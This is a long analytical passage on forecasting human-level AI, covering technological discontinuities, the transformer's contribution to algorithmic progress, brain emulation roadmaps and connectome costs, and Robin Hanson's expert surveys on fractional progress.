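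Progress in computer Go then sped up from a stone a year, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson readily called AlphaGo a lump, but he thought it no more unusual than other lumps in 70 years of computing. He had argued before that one large gain, like one big earthquake, should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often such events occur, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

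In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) and her colleagues at AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps in 37 technological trends. They found ten events that clearly added more than a century's worth of progress at once, and another five that clearly added between ten and a hundred years' worth. Explosives, for example, had gone from about half the strength of TNT to about twice its strength over a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, weight for weight.

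Some of the jumps followed from gradual progress. Aeroplanes became faster and flew farther year by year, but none could improve the record for crossing the Atlantic until one had the range to reach the other side. When two pilots managed it in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Someone could have predicted this jump from the trends in aircraft range and speed, but not from the Atlantic record alone. Hanson's threshold for culture works the same way.

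According to the LessWrong post *A prior for technological discontinuities*, AI Impacts found at least one large, clear jump in 32% of the trends. The post separately judged that 12 of 50 technologies showed a "big" discontinuity, and guessed that a third of these, or 8% of the total, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. The lower figure is probably the better guide to an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts (2015) chose trends that it thought might contain jumps and describes its result as a loose upper bound. Neither percentage is a chance per year. Some of the trends cover centuries or more, so the chance of a jump in any particular decade is much smaller.

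### The transformer

Language models now provide a more direct test. Most use the transformer, a neural network design from 2017 that processes all the words of a passage at once. The previous leading design, the LSTM (long short-term memory), processes them one after another. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

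Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain that factor. They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computing each version needed to reach the same score. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Adding published estimates for changes the team did not test raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

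The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, and found that the transformer's advantage grew. The transformer needed about an eighth as much computing as the LSTM to reach a low standard of performance, and about a 29th as much to reach a higher one. The team extrapolated an advantage of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 models, and of 352-fold at the scale of 2023 models, even for an early version of the transformer. Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6.

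These gains multiply to about 3,360, so Gundlach and colleagues compare them by their logarithms. On that scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the progress they could explain, or 88% together with Chinchilla scaling. That leaves a factor of 6.5 in the estimate of 22,000 unexplained. If all of it came from small improvements, the transformer's share would fall to about 59%, still a very large share for one invention.

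These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The team fitted its curves to training runs that started at 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²², the budget of a notable model in 2023. A small error in the slope would change the result considerably. Few people have studied how best to train large LSTMs, so the old design may be better than these figures suggest. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning and from models that reason at length before they answer.

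Others have put the transformer's contribution lower. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used published machine translation results to estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain. In one of their two comparisons, the best earlier English-to-French system had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, and a basic transformer did as well or better with 3.3 × 10¹⁸. They also cite Ho and colleagues for the claim that the transformer accounts for nearly 20% of the improvement in language modelling since 2015. Yet Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with a 60-fold gain, which is about 41% of a 22,000-fold gain on the logarithmic scale. The share depends heavily on the period, what counts as improvement and the size of the models.

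Even at the low end, the transformer looks like the kind of example that Hanson asked for in 2019. It fits his broader view of innovation, which always allowed for a few big advances, better than it fits his view that architecture deserves little of the credit.

But it did not give one team control of the field. Its inventors published the design and their competitors adopted it. The benefit then grew over several years as companies trained larger models. Sanderson and colleagues found that some methods that help large models made their small ones worse. A small group with little computing power might therefore not notice that its idea was good. This counts against a sudden takeover by an obscure project, but it also means that a large company could be surprised by how well an idea works at full scale.

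### A few ideas and a great deal of computing power

Human-level AI might need only a few fairly simple ideas, if people run them on enough computers. Hanson made a similar claim in 2011, when he wrote that most successes in AI come when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. Gundlach and colleagues' results are also consistent with this view, since the most valuable idea they studied became more valuable as computing budgets rose.

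Computing power also shows how small steps can add up quickly. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from ordinary chip improvements at about 32-fold over ten years. At that rate, a ten-million-fold increase would take about 46 years. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train language models grew by that much in about ten years, mostly because companies spent far more money. A forecaster who correctly expected steady hardware progress but assumed that budgets would stay the same would have predicted that this growth would take decades longer than it did.

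Spending cannot grow at that pace forever. If shortages of chips, electricity or money slow it, Gundlach and colleagues expect progress in algorithms to slow as well, because the largest gains appear only at large scale. This route therefore removes much of the reason to expect human-level AI to arrive late, but does not guarantee that it will arrive early. The timing depends on how much computing human-level AI needs, which neither the innovation literature nor the comparison with chimpanzees can show.

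Data centres cost a great deal, take years to build and are hard to hide, and several companies can afford them. Progress during an AI takeoff should therefore be fairly gradual and visible, as Hanson argued, unless it reaches a threshold. But intelligence may depend on only a short list of essential ideas, which favours Yudkowsky's view of its nature.

Readers who accept all of this can still disagree about who was right, because a language model has a simple training method and an enormous amount of learned detail. Hanson predicted in 2011 that the abilities of future superintelligences would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", and his supporters can point to the countless facts and skills that a model picks up from its training text. Yudkowsky's supporters can answer that a single general method learned them all, so nobody had to supply them one at a time.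 That answer matters more for predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because building each piece of knowledge by hand might well take centuries, but a model can learn a great many in one training run.

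## Engineering forecasts for brain emulation

Hanson expected people to copy the human brain, including everything it has learned, before they knew how to design a substitute. Whether people can copy a brain is largely an engineering question.

### Copying without understanding

An emulation needs a scanner that records the fine structure of a whole brain, a model of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and a computer fast enough to run all the modelled cells together. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University set out these requirements in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap they wrote after a May 2007 workshop that Hanson attended. They borrowed the idea from programs that let a new computer run an old computer's software by imitating what the old machine's processor and memory did at each step. Whoever writes such a program need not know how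 the software works.

A team that copies a brain would likewise need to know how a neuron or synapse responds to its neighbours, but not why the cortex is organised as it is. If thinking depends on a rhythm shared by millions of neurons, a correct model of those neurons will produce the rhythm even if nobody has noticed it.

Brain emulation works only if the team can ignore everything below some level of detail. In a computer chip, the logic doesn't depend on the exact path of each electron, so an emulator only has to track ones and zeros. A turbulent fluid has no such cut-off, so a model must follow the motion at the smallest scale to predict the whole. If brains are like turbulence, emulation is probably infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom also concede that the team would need some understanding of the brain, both to decide which data to collect and to test the result.

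### The roadmap's dates

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from whole modules of thought down to quantum mechanics. In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough, which would require images with a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Two participants suspected that the first emulations would need level 8 or 9.

They then estimated the computing power needed for each level. At level 5, for example, they divided the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments. Updating each compartment takes about 1,000 operations and happens 10,000 times a second, for a total of 10²² operations a second. To get a date, they extended the trend in computing power per dollar, which was growing tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

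| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million, ordinary computers | Same, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firing of each neuron, state of each connection | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Also ion channels and electric currents | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of chemicals in each compartment | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 8 | Also proteins and their states | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |

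A project with $1 billion could start 19 years earlier on the slower trend and 11 years earlier on the faster one. The last column seems to contain an error. It starts from 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2008, a speed that then required a machine costing about $100 million, so the dates for $1 million should be about seven years later. The correction doesn't change the roadmap's main conclusion, that human emulation "should be possible before mid-century" if level 5 is detailed enough. Sandberg and Bostrom expected emulations of simple mammals one or two decades before that.

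But these dates are only for the hardware. A mass market pays for better computers, while few people work on scanning large volumes of brain or on inferring a cell's behaviour from its image. Sandberg and Bostrom thought progress in those areas was the hardest to forecast, and gave the computing dates as the earliest possible dates for emulation.

Hanson allowed more time in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a society of brain emulations, or ems, which supposes that they arrive sometime in roughly the next century. He estimated that ordinary AI would take two to four centuries at past rates of progress, so ems could arrive decades later than he supposed and still precede it.

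### How ems would spread

Hanson gave no date in the 2008 debate, but he described the order of events in "Emulations Go Foom", a chapter of his book with Yudkowsky. He thought an attempt with a 1% chance of success might be worth a trillion dollars to society, but no investor would risk that much. Once an attempt cost less than a billion, dozens of groups would try, and most would fail within a decade. When one succeeded, money would pour in, and Hanson doubted that the leader could stay much more than a year ahead.

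The first brain emulation, or "em", might cost more to run than any human worker earns. Its makers would look for shortcuts to lower the cost, and would start selling copies once an em cost less than people in some profession. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept ems. Ems would then work on better chips and cheaper ems, which would speed up the whole economy rather than just one firm.

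Shulman thought that the leading project could get much further ahead, because it could run copies of its own best engineers instead of hiring. He described its progress with three quantities: s, the researcher-years of work done so far; h, the amount of computing hardware; and e, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The stock of work then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h·e(s)

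If e rises in proportion to s, the work doubles at a steady rate, and ten times as much hardware makes each doubling take a tenth as long. If e rises more slowly than s, the doublings take longer and longer. If e rises faster than s, the doublings get shorter and progress explodes. Shulman expected a government to seize the technology and devote a large share of the country's server farms to it. Hanson expected the easy savings to run out after a few factors of ten.

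Nobody can measure e until there are emulated researchers, so the equation doesn't settle the dispute. It also doesn't affect the arrival date, since even Shulman's explosion starts only after someone has built an affordable em.

### Wiring maps and working brains

By 2025, scanning had advanced a long way in small animals. A connectome is a map of all the connections in a nervous system. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviewed progress in five species.

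| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | Largest recordings of living neurons | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete | About half | Some basic behaviours |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Imaged, still being checked | About 80% of the brain | Mostly single circuits |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands | Feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million | Parts of the cortex |
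| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Tiny regions | Feasibility tests |

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but it usually reveals little about how strongly they affect one another or how the chemicals around them change their behaviour. Researchers have to get this information from recordings of living brains, or infer it from the molecules in dead ones. They very rarely have both a wiring map and recordings from the same animal.

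A program can behave like a particular person without being an emulation of that person. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would have the writer's memory of the event, or would report having no memory of it. They call the diary model a simulation, because it matches the writer's output without reproducing the process that caused it.

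The first connectome of the worm *C. elegans* appeared in 1986, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate straight away. As of 2026, nobody has a faithful emulation of the worm. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, explains part of the reason in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). A crawling worm twists into shapes that current software can't track, so the best recordings of moving worms cover less than a third of the neurons. This makes the worm a poor test of whether emulation is possible, but it also means that a forecast for finishing a connectome can't be treated as a forecast for an emulation.

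Researchers have got further with the fly. In 2024 a group at Berkeley used the full connectome to build a model that responded to simulated sugar much as real flies do. However, they silenced most of the virtual brain to prevent interference, and the virtual fly could not fly, learn or court a mate. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a brain model to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the brain model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. That is roughly nine-tenths of the fly's neurons, while the web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, by Zanichelli and colleagues, sets a minimum of 95% for a whole brain. The company is more modest in its own post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress".

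Emulating even a fly may require more than its brain. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of the fly's entire nervous system, including its links with the rest of the body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior*, the map shows many local circuits that together coordinate behaviour, which challenges the idea that the brain controls everything centrally. The 2008 roadmap assumed that an emulation would need the brain and only some parts of the body.

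In 2024, a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. Schons reports that the simulation took 14,000 graphics processors and ran at 1/120th of natural speed. It is much better evidence about computers than about any person's brain, because the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot show individual cells, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a real one.

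Computing power is therefore less of an obstacle than the roadmap expected. The web edition puts a human-scale simulation with simple neurons at about 10¹⁹ operations a second, ten times the roadmap's figure for level 4. Schons thinks 20,000 processors could supply this, though they would spend much of their time moving data. They would cost far more than $1 million, but large data centres have that much hardware. Researchers lack the data to set the model's parameters.

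### Prices and present forecasts

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen quickly, from about $16,500 in today's money for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent maps of small animals. Mouse neurons are much larger and more branched, and checking one by hand can take 40 hours or more. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years, with imaging costing $200 million to $300 million and human checking another $7 billion to $21 billion.

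Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million might be enough, though later in the same essay he puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions. Three inventions account for most of the difference. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size and photograph it with ordinary light. They can label each neuron with its own combination of coloured proteins to make it easier to trace. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI system that traces neurons, cuts human checking by a factor of about 80. No one has yet mapped a whole mouse brain this way.

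A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. Schons extrapolates that the first human scan would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. To map a human brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost to about a cent per neuron.

His forecasts for working emulations are:

| Brain | Date | Cost | Allowance for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or zebrafish larva | In three to eight years | About $100 million | Not given |
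| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten more years, ten times the cost |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions | 20 to 50 more years, ten times the cost |

He calls the mouse and human figures optimistic, and they depend on the fly or fish succeeding first. The human budget is lower than his own estimate for the first scan, so it also depends on scanning becoming much cheaper. With his full allowance for error, the human date could slip to the late 2090s, which is still within the century or so that Hanson allowed.

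However, the emulations Schons forecasts would be less useful than Hanson's ems. He expects the first ones to combine data from many individuals, because no single brain will supply enough. They would not have any particular person's memories or skills. Hanson's economy starts with copies of people who are already good at their jobs, and a generic brain might need years of education before it could compete with them.

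### Which would come first

Sandberg and Bostrom listed "other technologies overtaking" emulation, AI among them, as a risk to their forecast. For example, neuroscientists might learn enough from partly finished emulations to help others write an AI. An AI researcher could use a single good principle of how brains learn, whereas an emulation needs an adequate model of every relevant type of cell.

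In 2008 Yudkowsky raised a related objection to Hanson's assumption that engineers would make ems hundreds or thousands of times cheaper to run. He doubted that anyone could do this without understanding the brain's software well enough to write a new AI. Hanson replied that the first em would probably contain far more detail than it needed, so engineers could remove much of it. The roadmap's figures support his reply, since going from level 6 to level 5 cuts the computation required by a factor of a thousand. To make that cut, engineers would have to learn which chemicals affect a neuron's signals, but they would not need to know how a mind works.

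His reply does not cover what researchers might learn before the first em exists. For that chapter he had assumed emulation without other forms of machine intelligence, and he left the question of how likely that was to another post. He did say that, from his experience in AI, he expected designing minds to remain very hard even for a rich society of ems.

AI has advanced mostly without help from brain scans. Schons compares language models to aircraft, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. AI now helps connectomics instead, by tracing neurons. So the objection was probably right that emulation would lose its lead, but wrong about the reason.

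Hanson argued for emulation on the grounds that, unlike AI designed piece by piece, it doesn't require people to understand what they are building. Companies that train large neural networks don't need that understanding either. They also don't have to scan brains, can sell each partial success, and have far more people and money than emulation researchers do. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

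Forecast dates also suggest that AI will arrive before ems. Schons's optimistic date for a generic human emulation is the late 2040s, with the uncertainty almost entirely towards later years. The central estimates in the latest AI Impacts and Forecasting Research Institute surveys were 2042 for machines that can do every task and 2050 for AGI. For ems to come first, AI would probably have to stall for decades while neuroscience kept advancing. Faster neuroscience might not change the order, because the most likely cause of a great acceleration is AI that can already do much of the research. Schons doubts that even such AI would help enormously, since many of the delays come from handling living and dead tissue.

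Emulation is therefore very unlikely to come first, so ems are also unlikely to cause the next jump in economic growth, although Hanson had expected them to.

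## Expert surveys on the fraction of progress made

Hanson asked roughly fifteen AI researchers what fraction of the distance to human level their subfields had covered in the past twenty years. Dividing twenty years by such a fractional-progress estimate gives the time needed to cover the whole distance at the same pace, which is how he got his figure of two to four centuries for ordinary AI.

### Hanson's question

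In August 2012 Hanson gave a talk at the conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), which specialists in probability had founded when the rest of the field showed little interest in their work. At a larger conference in 1991, someone had asked Hanson how his paper could be AI if it used maths. The demonstration that most impressed him in 2012 was a program that described simple videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true of the video, and 7.9% as describing something important in it. Hanson thought this was good work on a very hard problem.

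In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that over twenty years the areas of AI he knew best, which used probability, had covered 5 to 10% of the distance from where they started to human-level abilities. He had noticed no acceleration, and he thought progress had slowed over thirty years because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance. A few other people at UAI with twenty years in the field roughly agreed.

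Over the next five years, he asked the same questions of researchers he met at conferences, at closed workshops and after his own talks. Most of the answers came from people he named.

| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None noticeable |
| 2012 | A few people at UAI | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None noticeable |
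| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticeable |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticeable |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not recorded |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not recorded |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level at the start | Not recorded |
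| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Peter Norvig | Language; constraint satisfaction | Agreed with Cardie and Faltings | Not recorded |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not recorded |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
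| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already at human level at the start | Not recorded |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last five years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not recorded |

Hanson wanted people to judge their field as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier. Anyone who defines a field in hindsight can include only the parts that went well, and will then report great progress.

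He explained the other condition, twenty years of experience, to AI Impacts in 2019. In the 1960s, he said, people thought a machine able to play chess could do anything. Researchers who have since seen many methods applied to many problems can list the simplifying assumptions behind an impressive result, while someone new to the field sees only the result and is tempted to think human-level AI is close.

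Hanson also thought his question suited the way people think. When asked about something distant and abstract, people rely on a simple theory and overlook messy details. Most people expect to have a happy marriage, but when asked whether a particular relationship will go well next week, they think of everything that might go wrong. Similarly, a researcher who gives a date for human-level AI is relying on a simple theory, while one who looks back over twenty years of work on a particular problem remembers the obstacles that remain.

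This is a sensible reason to ask researchers about the past, but their answer is a fraction, and only the numerator describes past progress. The denominator is the total progress needed to reach human-level AI. Nobody has reached that level, so researchers can picture the total only in the abstract way that Hanson distrusts.

### From a fraction to a date

If a subfield covers 5% of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years at that rate, of which 380 remain. An answer of 10% leaves 180 years, and Cardie's 20% leaves 80. Hall's "under 1%" leaves more than 1,980, and Husfeldt's answer leaves more than 3,980.

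In his original post, Hanson concluded that there was probably "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries". *The Age of Em* gives a more precise figure of two to four centuries (20 years divided by 10% and by 5%) for half of the subfields to reach human-level abilities. He thought a broadly capable AI would need human-level abilities in most subfields, and so would probably take even longer.

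Hanson tended to omit the qualification when he summarised the argument. In his talk *The Age of Em*, he went straight from progress of 5 to 10% in 20 years to "2 to 4 centuries" for human-level software. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, he predicted that computers would be as capable as the brain within about a century if emulation succeeds, and in two to four centuries if it does not.

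He also told the audience that researchers typically saw no noticeable acceleration. That was true of the answers from 2012, but from 2014 on, four of the six people who gave a view on the pace thought it had increased. Three of those four said the change had come within the last five years or less, roughly when deep learning, the training of large neural networks, took over much of the field.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* converts Hanson's answers into waiting times from 2020 and finds a median of 372 years. A single answer of 5%, given in 2012, produces exactly this number, because it implies a wait of 380 years, eight of which had passed by 2020.

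The median is sensitive to small choices. Excluding Hanson and Norvig, counting the UAI group as one answer of 7.5%, and treating constraint satisfaction as already finished gives fifteen answers with a median of 372 years. Adding Norvig as two more answers, since he agreed with Cardie about language and with Faltings about constraint satisfaction, lowers the median to about 240 years. It moves so far because the answers cluster around 5% and 10%, with little in between.

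### The survey of 2016

A larger group of researchers answered nearly the same question in 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Each received a random selection of the questions, and 111 answered the one about the fraction of progress made.

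Respondents considered three points: where their area stood when they began working in it, where it stood now, and where it would need to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks studied in it. They then estimated what fraction of the distance from the first point to the third the area had covered. This wording is clearer than Hanson's, but it measures progress over each person's career instead of a fixed 20 years.

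AI Impacts dropped the answers of 100% or more, which left 107, and extrapolated the rest as it had Hanson's.

| Group | Answers | Median wait from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | About 15 | 372 years | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years | 2056 |
| At least 20 years in the area | 8 | 142 years | 2162 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years | 2106 |
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 years | 2044 |
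| Answered about machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 years | 2052 |
| Answered about a narrower area | 70 | 44 years | 2064 |

(The last two counts add up to more than 107, so AI Impacts must have made a slip or put some answers in both groups.)

The two surveys' results differ by a factor of ten, although they use the same method. Respondents' experience explains part of the difference. When Hanson saw the first comparison, he suggested looking only at people with at least 20 years in their area, and this raised the 2016 figure from 36 years to 142. The rest may come from the choice of subfields. The 2016 survey covered only machine learning, while Hanson also asked about subfields such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation. If human-level AI needs those too, the 2016 survey left out some of the hard parts.

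### Why experienced researchers imply later dates

If someone who has worked in an area for 20 years thinks it has come 12% of the way in that time, the implied wait is about 142 years from 2020. For someone with six years in an area who thinks it has come 17.5% of the way, the implied wait is 24 years, because that person perceives more progress in less time.

They could both be right if progress has sped up, because the newcomer saw only the fast years while the veteran is averaging them with the slow ones. Grace and colleagues found some support for this. 67% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and only 10% said the first half. If the speed-up continues, even the newcomers' dates could be too late.

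Acceleration would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap, though. Suppose a newcomer has worked in a subfield for five years and a veteran for 25, and they agree on how much remains to be done. The veteran also saw the progress of the last five years, so the average pace the veteran has seen is at least a fifth of the pace the newcomer has seen, and the veteran's extrapolated wait is at most five times as long. Counted from 2016, the medians for the most and least experienced groups are 146 and 28 years. That ratio is slightly more than five, so this example couldn't produce it even if there had been no progress in the first 20 years.

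The career lengths in this example are guesses, and the two groups probably worked on different things. People tend to enter areas that are doing well, so newcomers may be concentrated in fast-moving areas. But the example suggests that the two groups also judge the distance to human-level AI differently.

Hanson thinks veterans judge progress better because they have learned how many difficulties don't show up in a good demonstration. AI Impacts similarly mentions that newcomers may overestimate the importance of what they have seen. But veterans can be wrong in the other direction, since someone who has spent 20 years on a method that didn't work well may not see how quickly a different method could solve the remaining problems.

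Grace and colleagues also asked researchers directly when human-level AI would arrive, and seniority, measured from the start of a person's PhD, did not predict the answers. If experience taught researchers that human-level AI was very far off, senior people should have given later dates. Hanson could reply that people answer such abstract questions badly, since the same survey produced average forecasts of 45 years until AI could do every task and 122 until it could do every occupation. That would be a fair reply, but his only support for his view of the veterans would then be eight people from the 2016 survey and his own conversations.

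### If the pace changes

An extrapolation of 380 years needs the pace to stay the same for 380 years. Suppose instead that progress starts at 0.25% of the distance a year, which is 5% in 20 years, and that the pace doubles every D years. The distance covered after t years is then

0.25% × (D / ln 2) × (2^(t/D) − 1)

The subfield reaches human level when this equals the remaining 95%. The middle column below assumes the pace begins to rise only now. The right-hand column assumes it was already rising at the same rate during the 20 years in which the subfield covered its 5%, so the current pace is above the average for those years.

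| Pace doubles every | Wait if the rise begins now | Wait if it began 20 years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 380 years | 380 years |
| 50 years | 132 years | 124 years |
| 20 years | 76 years | 68 years |
| 10 years | 48 years | 39 years |
| 5 years | 29 years | 21 years |

Even a slow acceleration removes most of the wait, and it would be hard to notice. If the pace doubles every 20 years, a subfield that covers 5% of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years covers about 2.1% in the first ten and 2.9% in the second. Few people could tell those two amounts apart, so a researcher could honestly report no noticeable acceleration when the true wait was 68 years.

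By the same calculation, if the pace halves every 50 years, the subfield will only ever cover another 18% of the distance and will never reach human level. Rossi and Meese both reported a slowdown, so someone who extends the perceived trend for Kautz and Legault should also extend it for them. The answers are too few and too mixed to show which trend is right, but they do show that "two to four centuries" is much too narrow a range, because it includes uncertainty about the fraction but not about the pace.

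### Computing power and effort

The roughly constant pace of progress that researchers reported for 1992 to 2012 depended on exponential growth in computing power, one of the main inputs to AI research. The price of computing had been falling tenfold about every 7.7 years, and the world economy was growing by about 3.5% a year. Together, these trends would give researchers about 800 times as much computing power after 20 years, even if AI's share of the economy stayed the same.

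In 2021, critics of Hanson's method argued that this leads to an absurd conclusion. If 5% progress took 20 years of such growth, then 372 more years of progress at the same pace means 372 more years of the same growth. Over that time, the price trend alone would multiply the available computing by about 10⁴⁸, and economic growth would multiply it by more than 10⁵ again. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. The extrapolation therefore puts human-level AI at the point where a single training run could use more than 10⁷⁶ operations.

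Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At room temperature, all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth could erase about 10⁵⁵ bits. Evolution produced human intelligence using only a tiny part of that energy. Human engineers can plan ahead, so it is very hard to believe that they would need far more.

The argument is weaker against the shorter estimates. Continuing the same trends for 142 years gives about 10⁴³ operations, which is still enormous, but continuing them for 36 years gives about 10²⁸, which isn't absurd.

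The argument shows that a constant pace of progress and steady growth in computing can't both last for 372 years, but that doesn't by itself mean AI will come early. One person could assume the growth will last as long as possible and conclude that progress will speed up, while another could expect progress to slow down or stop when the growth ends. A third could deny that computing was ever the main obstacle, because researchers might not know how to build a human-level AI even with unlimited computers.

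Hanson did not respond to a draft of the argument, but he had already addressed part of it. When he wrote about the em economy, he measured the distance to human-level AI in doublings of the economy instead of years. Three centuries at one doubling every 15 years is 20 doublings. If ems arrived halfway through and the economy then doubled every month, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months. So he agreed that progress depends on growth in resources, and his estimate of centuries came from converting doublings into years at the present rate of growth.

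Hanson also expected AI progress to slow relative to the economy, partly because hardware would improve more slowly than before. In a passage from *The Age of Em*, reproduced in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), he says that progress in algorithms "seems driven by hardware progress" and cites Grace's study of six domains. The blog post *AGI Timelines* (2016) disputes this reading. Grace found that algorithms and hardware had advanced at similar rates but did not say that one caused the other, and something else could have caused both.

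Measuring progress by resources makes Hanson's view more coherent and compatible with a good deal of growth. At 800-fold per 20 years, the recent ten-million-fold growth in computing for language models equals nearly half a century of growth. But if 800-fold growth covers only 5% of the distance to human-level AI, ten-million-fold growth covers only about 12%, so human-level AI would still be a long way off on this measure.

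Hanson's critics therefore need to show that the fractions themselves are misleading. For example, if savings of $1,000 double every ten years, they reach about $100,000 after 66 years, a tenth of a $1 million goal. Hanson's method would predict nearly 600 more years, but the savings reach $1 million in another 33. Counting doublings would have given the right answer, because two-thirds of them were done after 66 years.

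Researchers who say "5%" may be thinking of what their systems can do, which resembles counting dollars. Most of them would probably say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities was much less than 90% of the way to human level. Yet more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce humans, and most of the growth in brain size, came before chimpanzees appeared. If AI is similar, the experts' fractions will stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. This is plausible, but nobody can confirm it from the survey, because Hanson never asked which way people were counting.

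In *Book Review*, his review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, Alexander (2016) argued that even if the field had covered only 5 to 10% of the way to human-level AI in 20 years, it should go faster in future, with a bigger economy, better tools and more investment. Hanson argues in the book that more research funding usually produces much less than a proportionate increase in progress. Alexander found that the study Hanson cited for this concerned government spending on farm research, and he thought private research often had much larger effects. *AGI Timelines* points out that elsewhere in the book Hanson also cites a broader study of all research spending in 30 countries.

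Hanson is probably right that returns diminish, but that doesn't justify assuming a constant rate of progress. He has said that progress seems to rise with roughly the square root of the number of researchers. If so, a hundredfold increase in the number of researchers makes progress ten times as fast and shortens 380 years to 38.

Such an increase was already under way when he published the book. In a 2016 Open Philanthropy study of AI forecasts, Muehlhauser quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's estimate that industry had probably invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the field began. Russell explained that once AI became good enough to sell, small improvements were worth large sums, which paid for more research. J. Storrs Hall, who had predicted this, compared it with aviation in a comment on Muehlhauser's post about the book. Almost nobody spent money on aeroplanes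 before 1910. Then people saw that they worked, and by the end of the 1920s Pan American was running scheduled international flights.

In his 2019 interview, Hanson accepted that past experience is irrelevant if "the regime would change", meaning the kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives. He thought the regime was still similar. The arrival of commercial money substantially changed two parts of that regime, the people and the incentives, though he could answer that AI had been through investment booms before.

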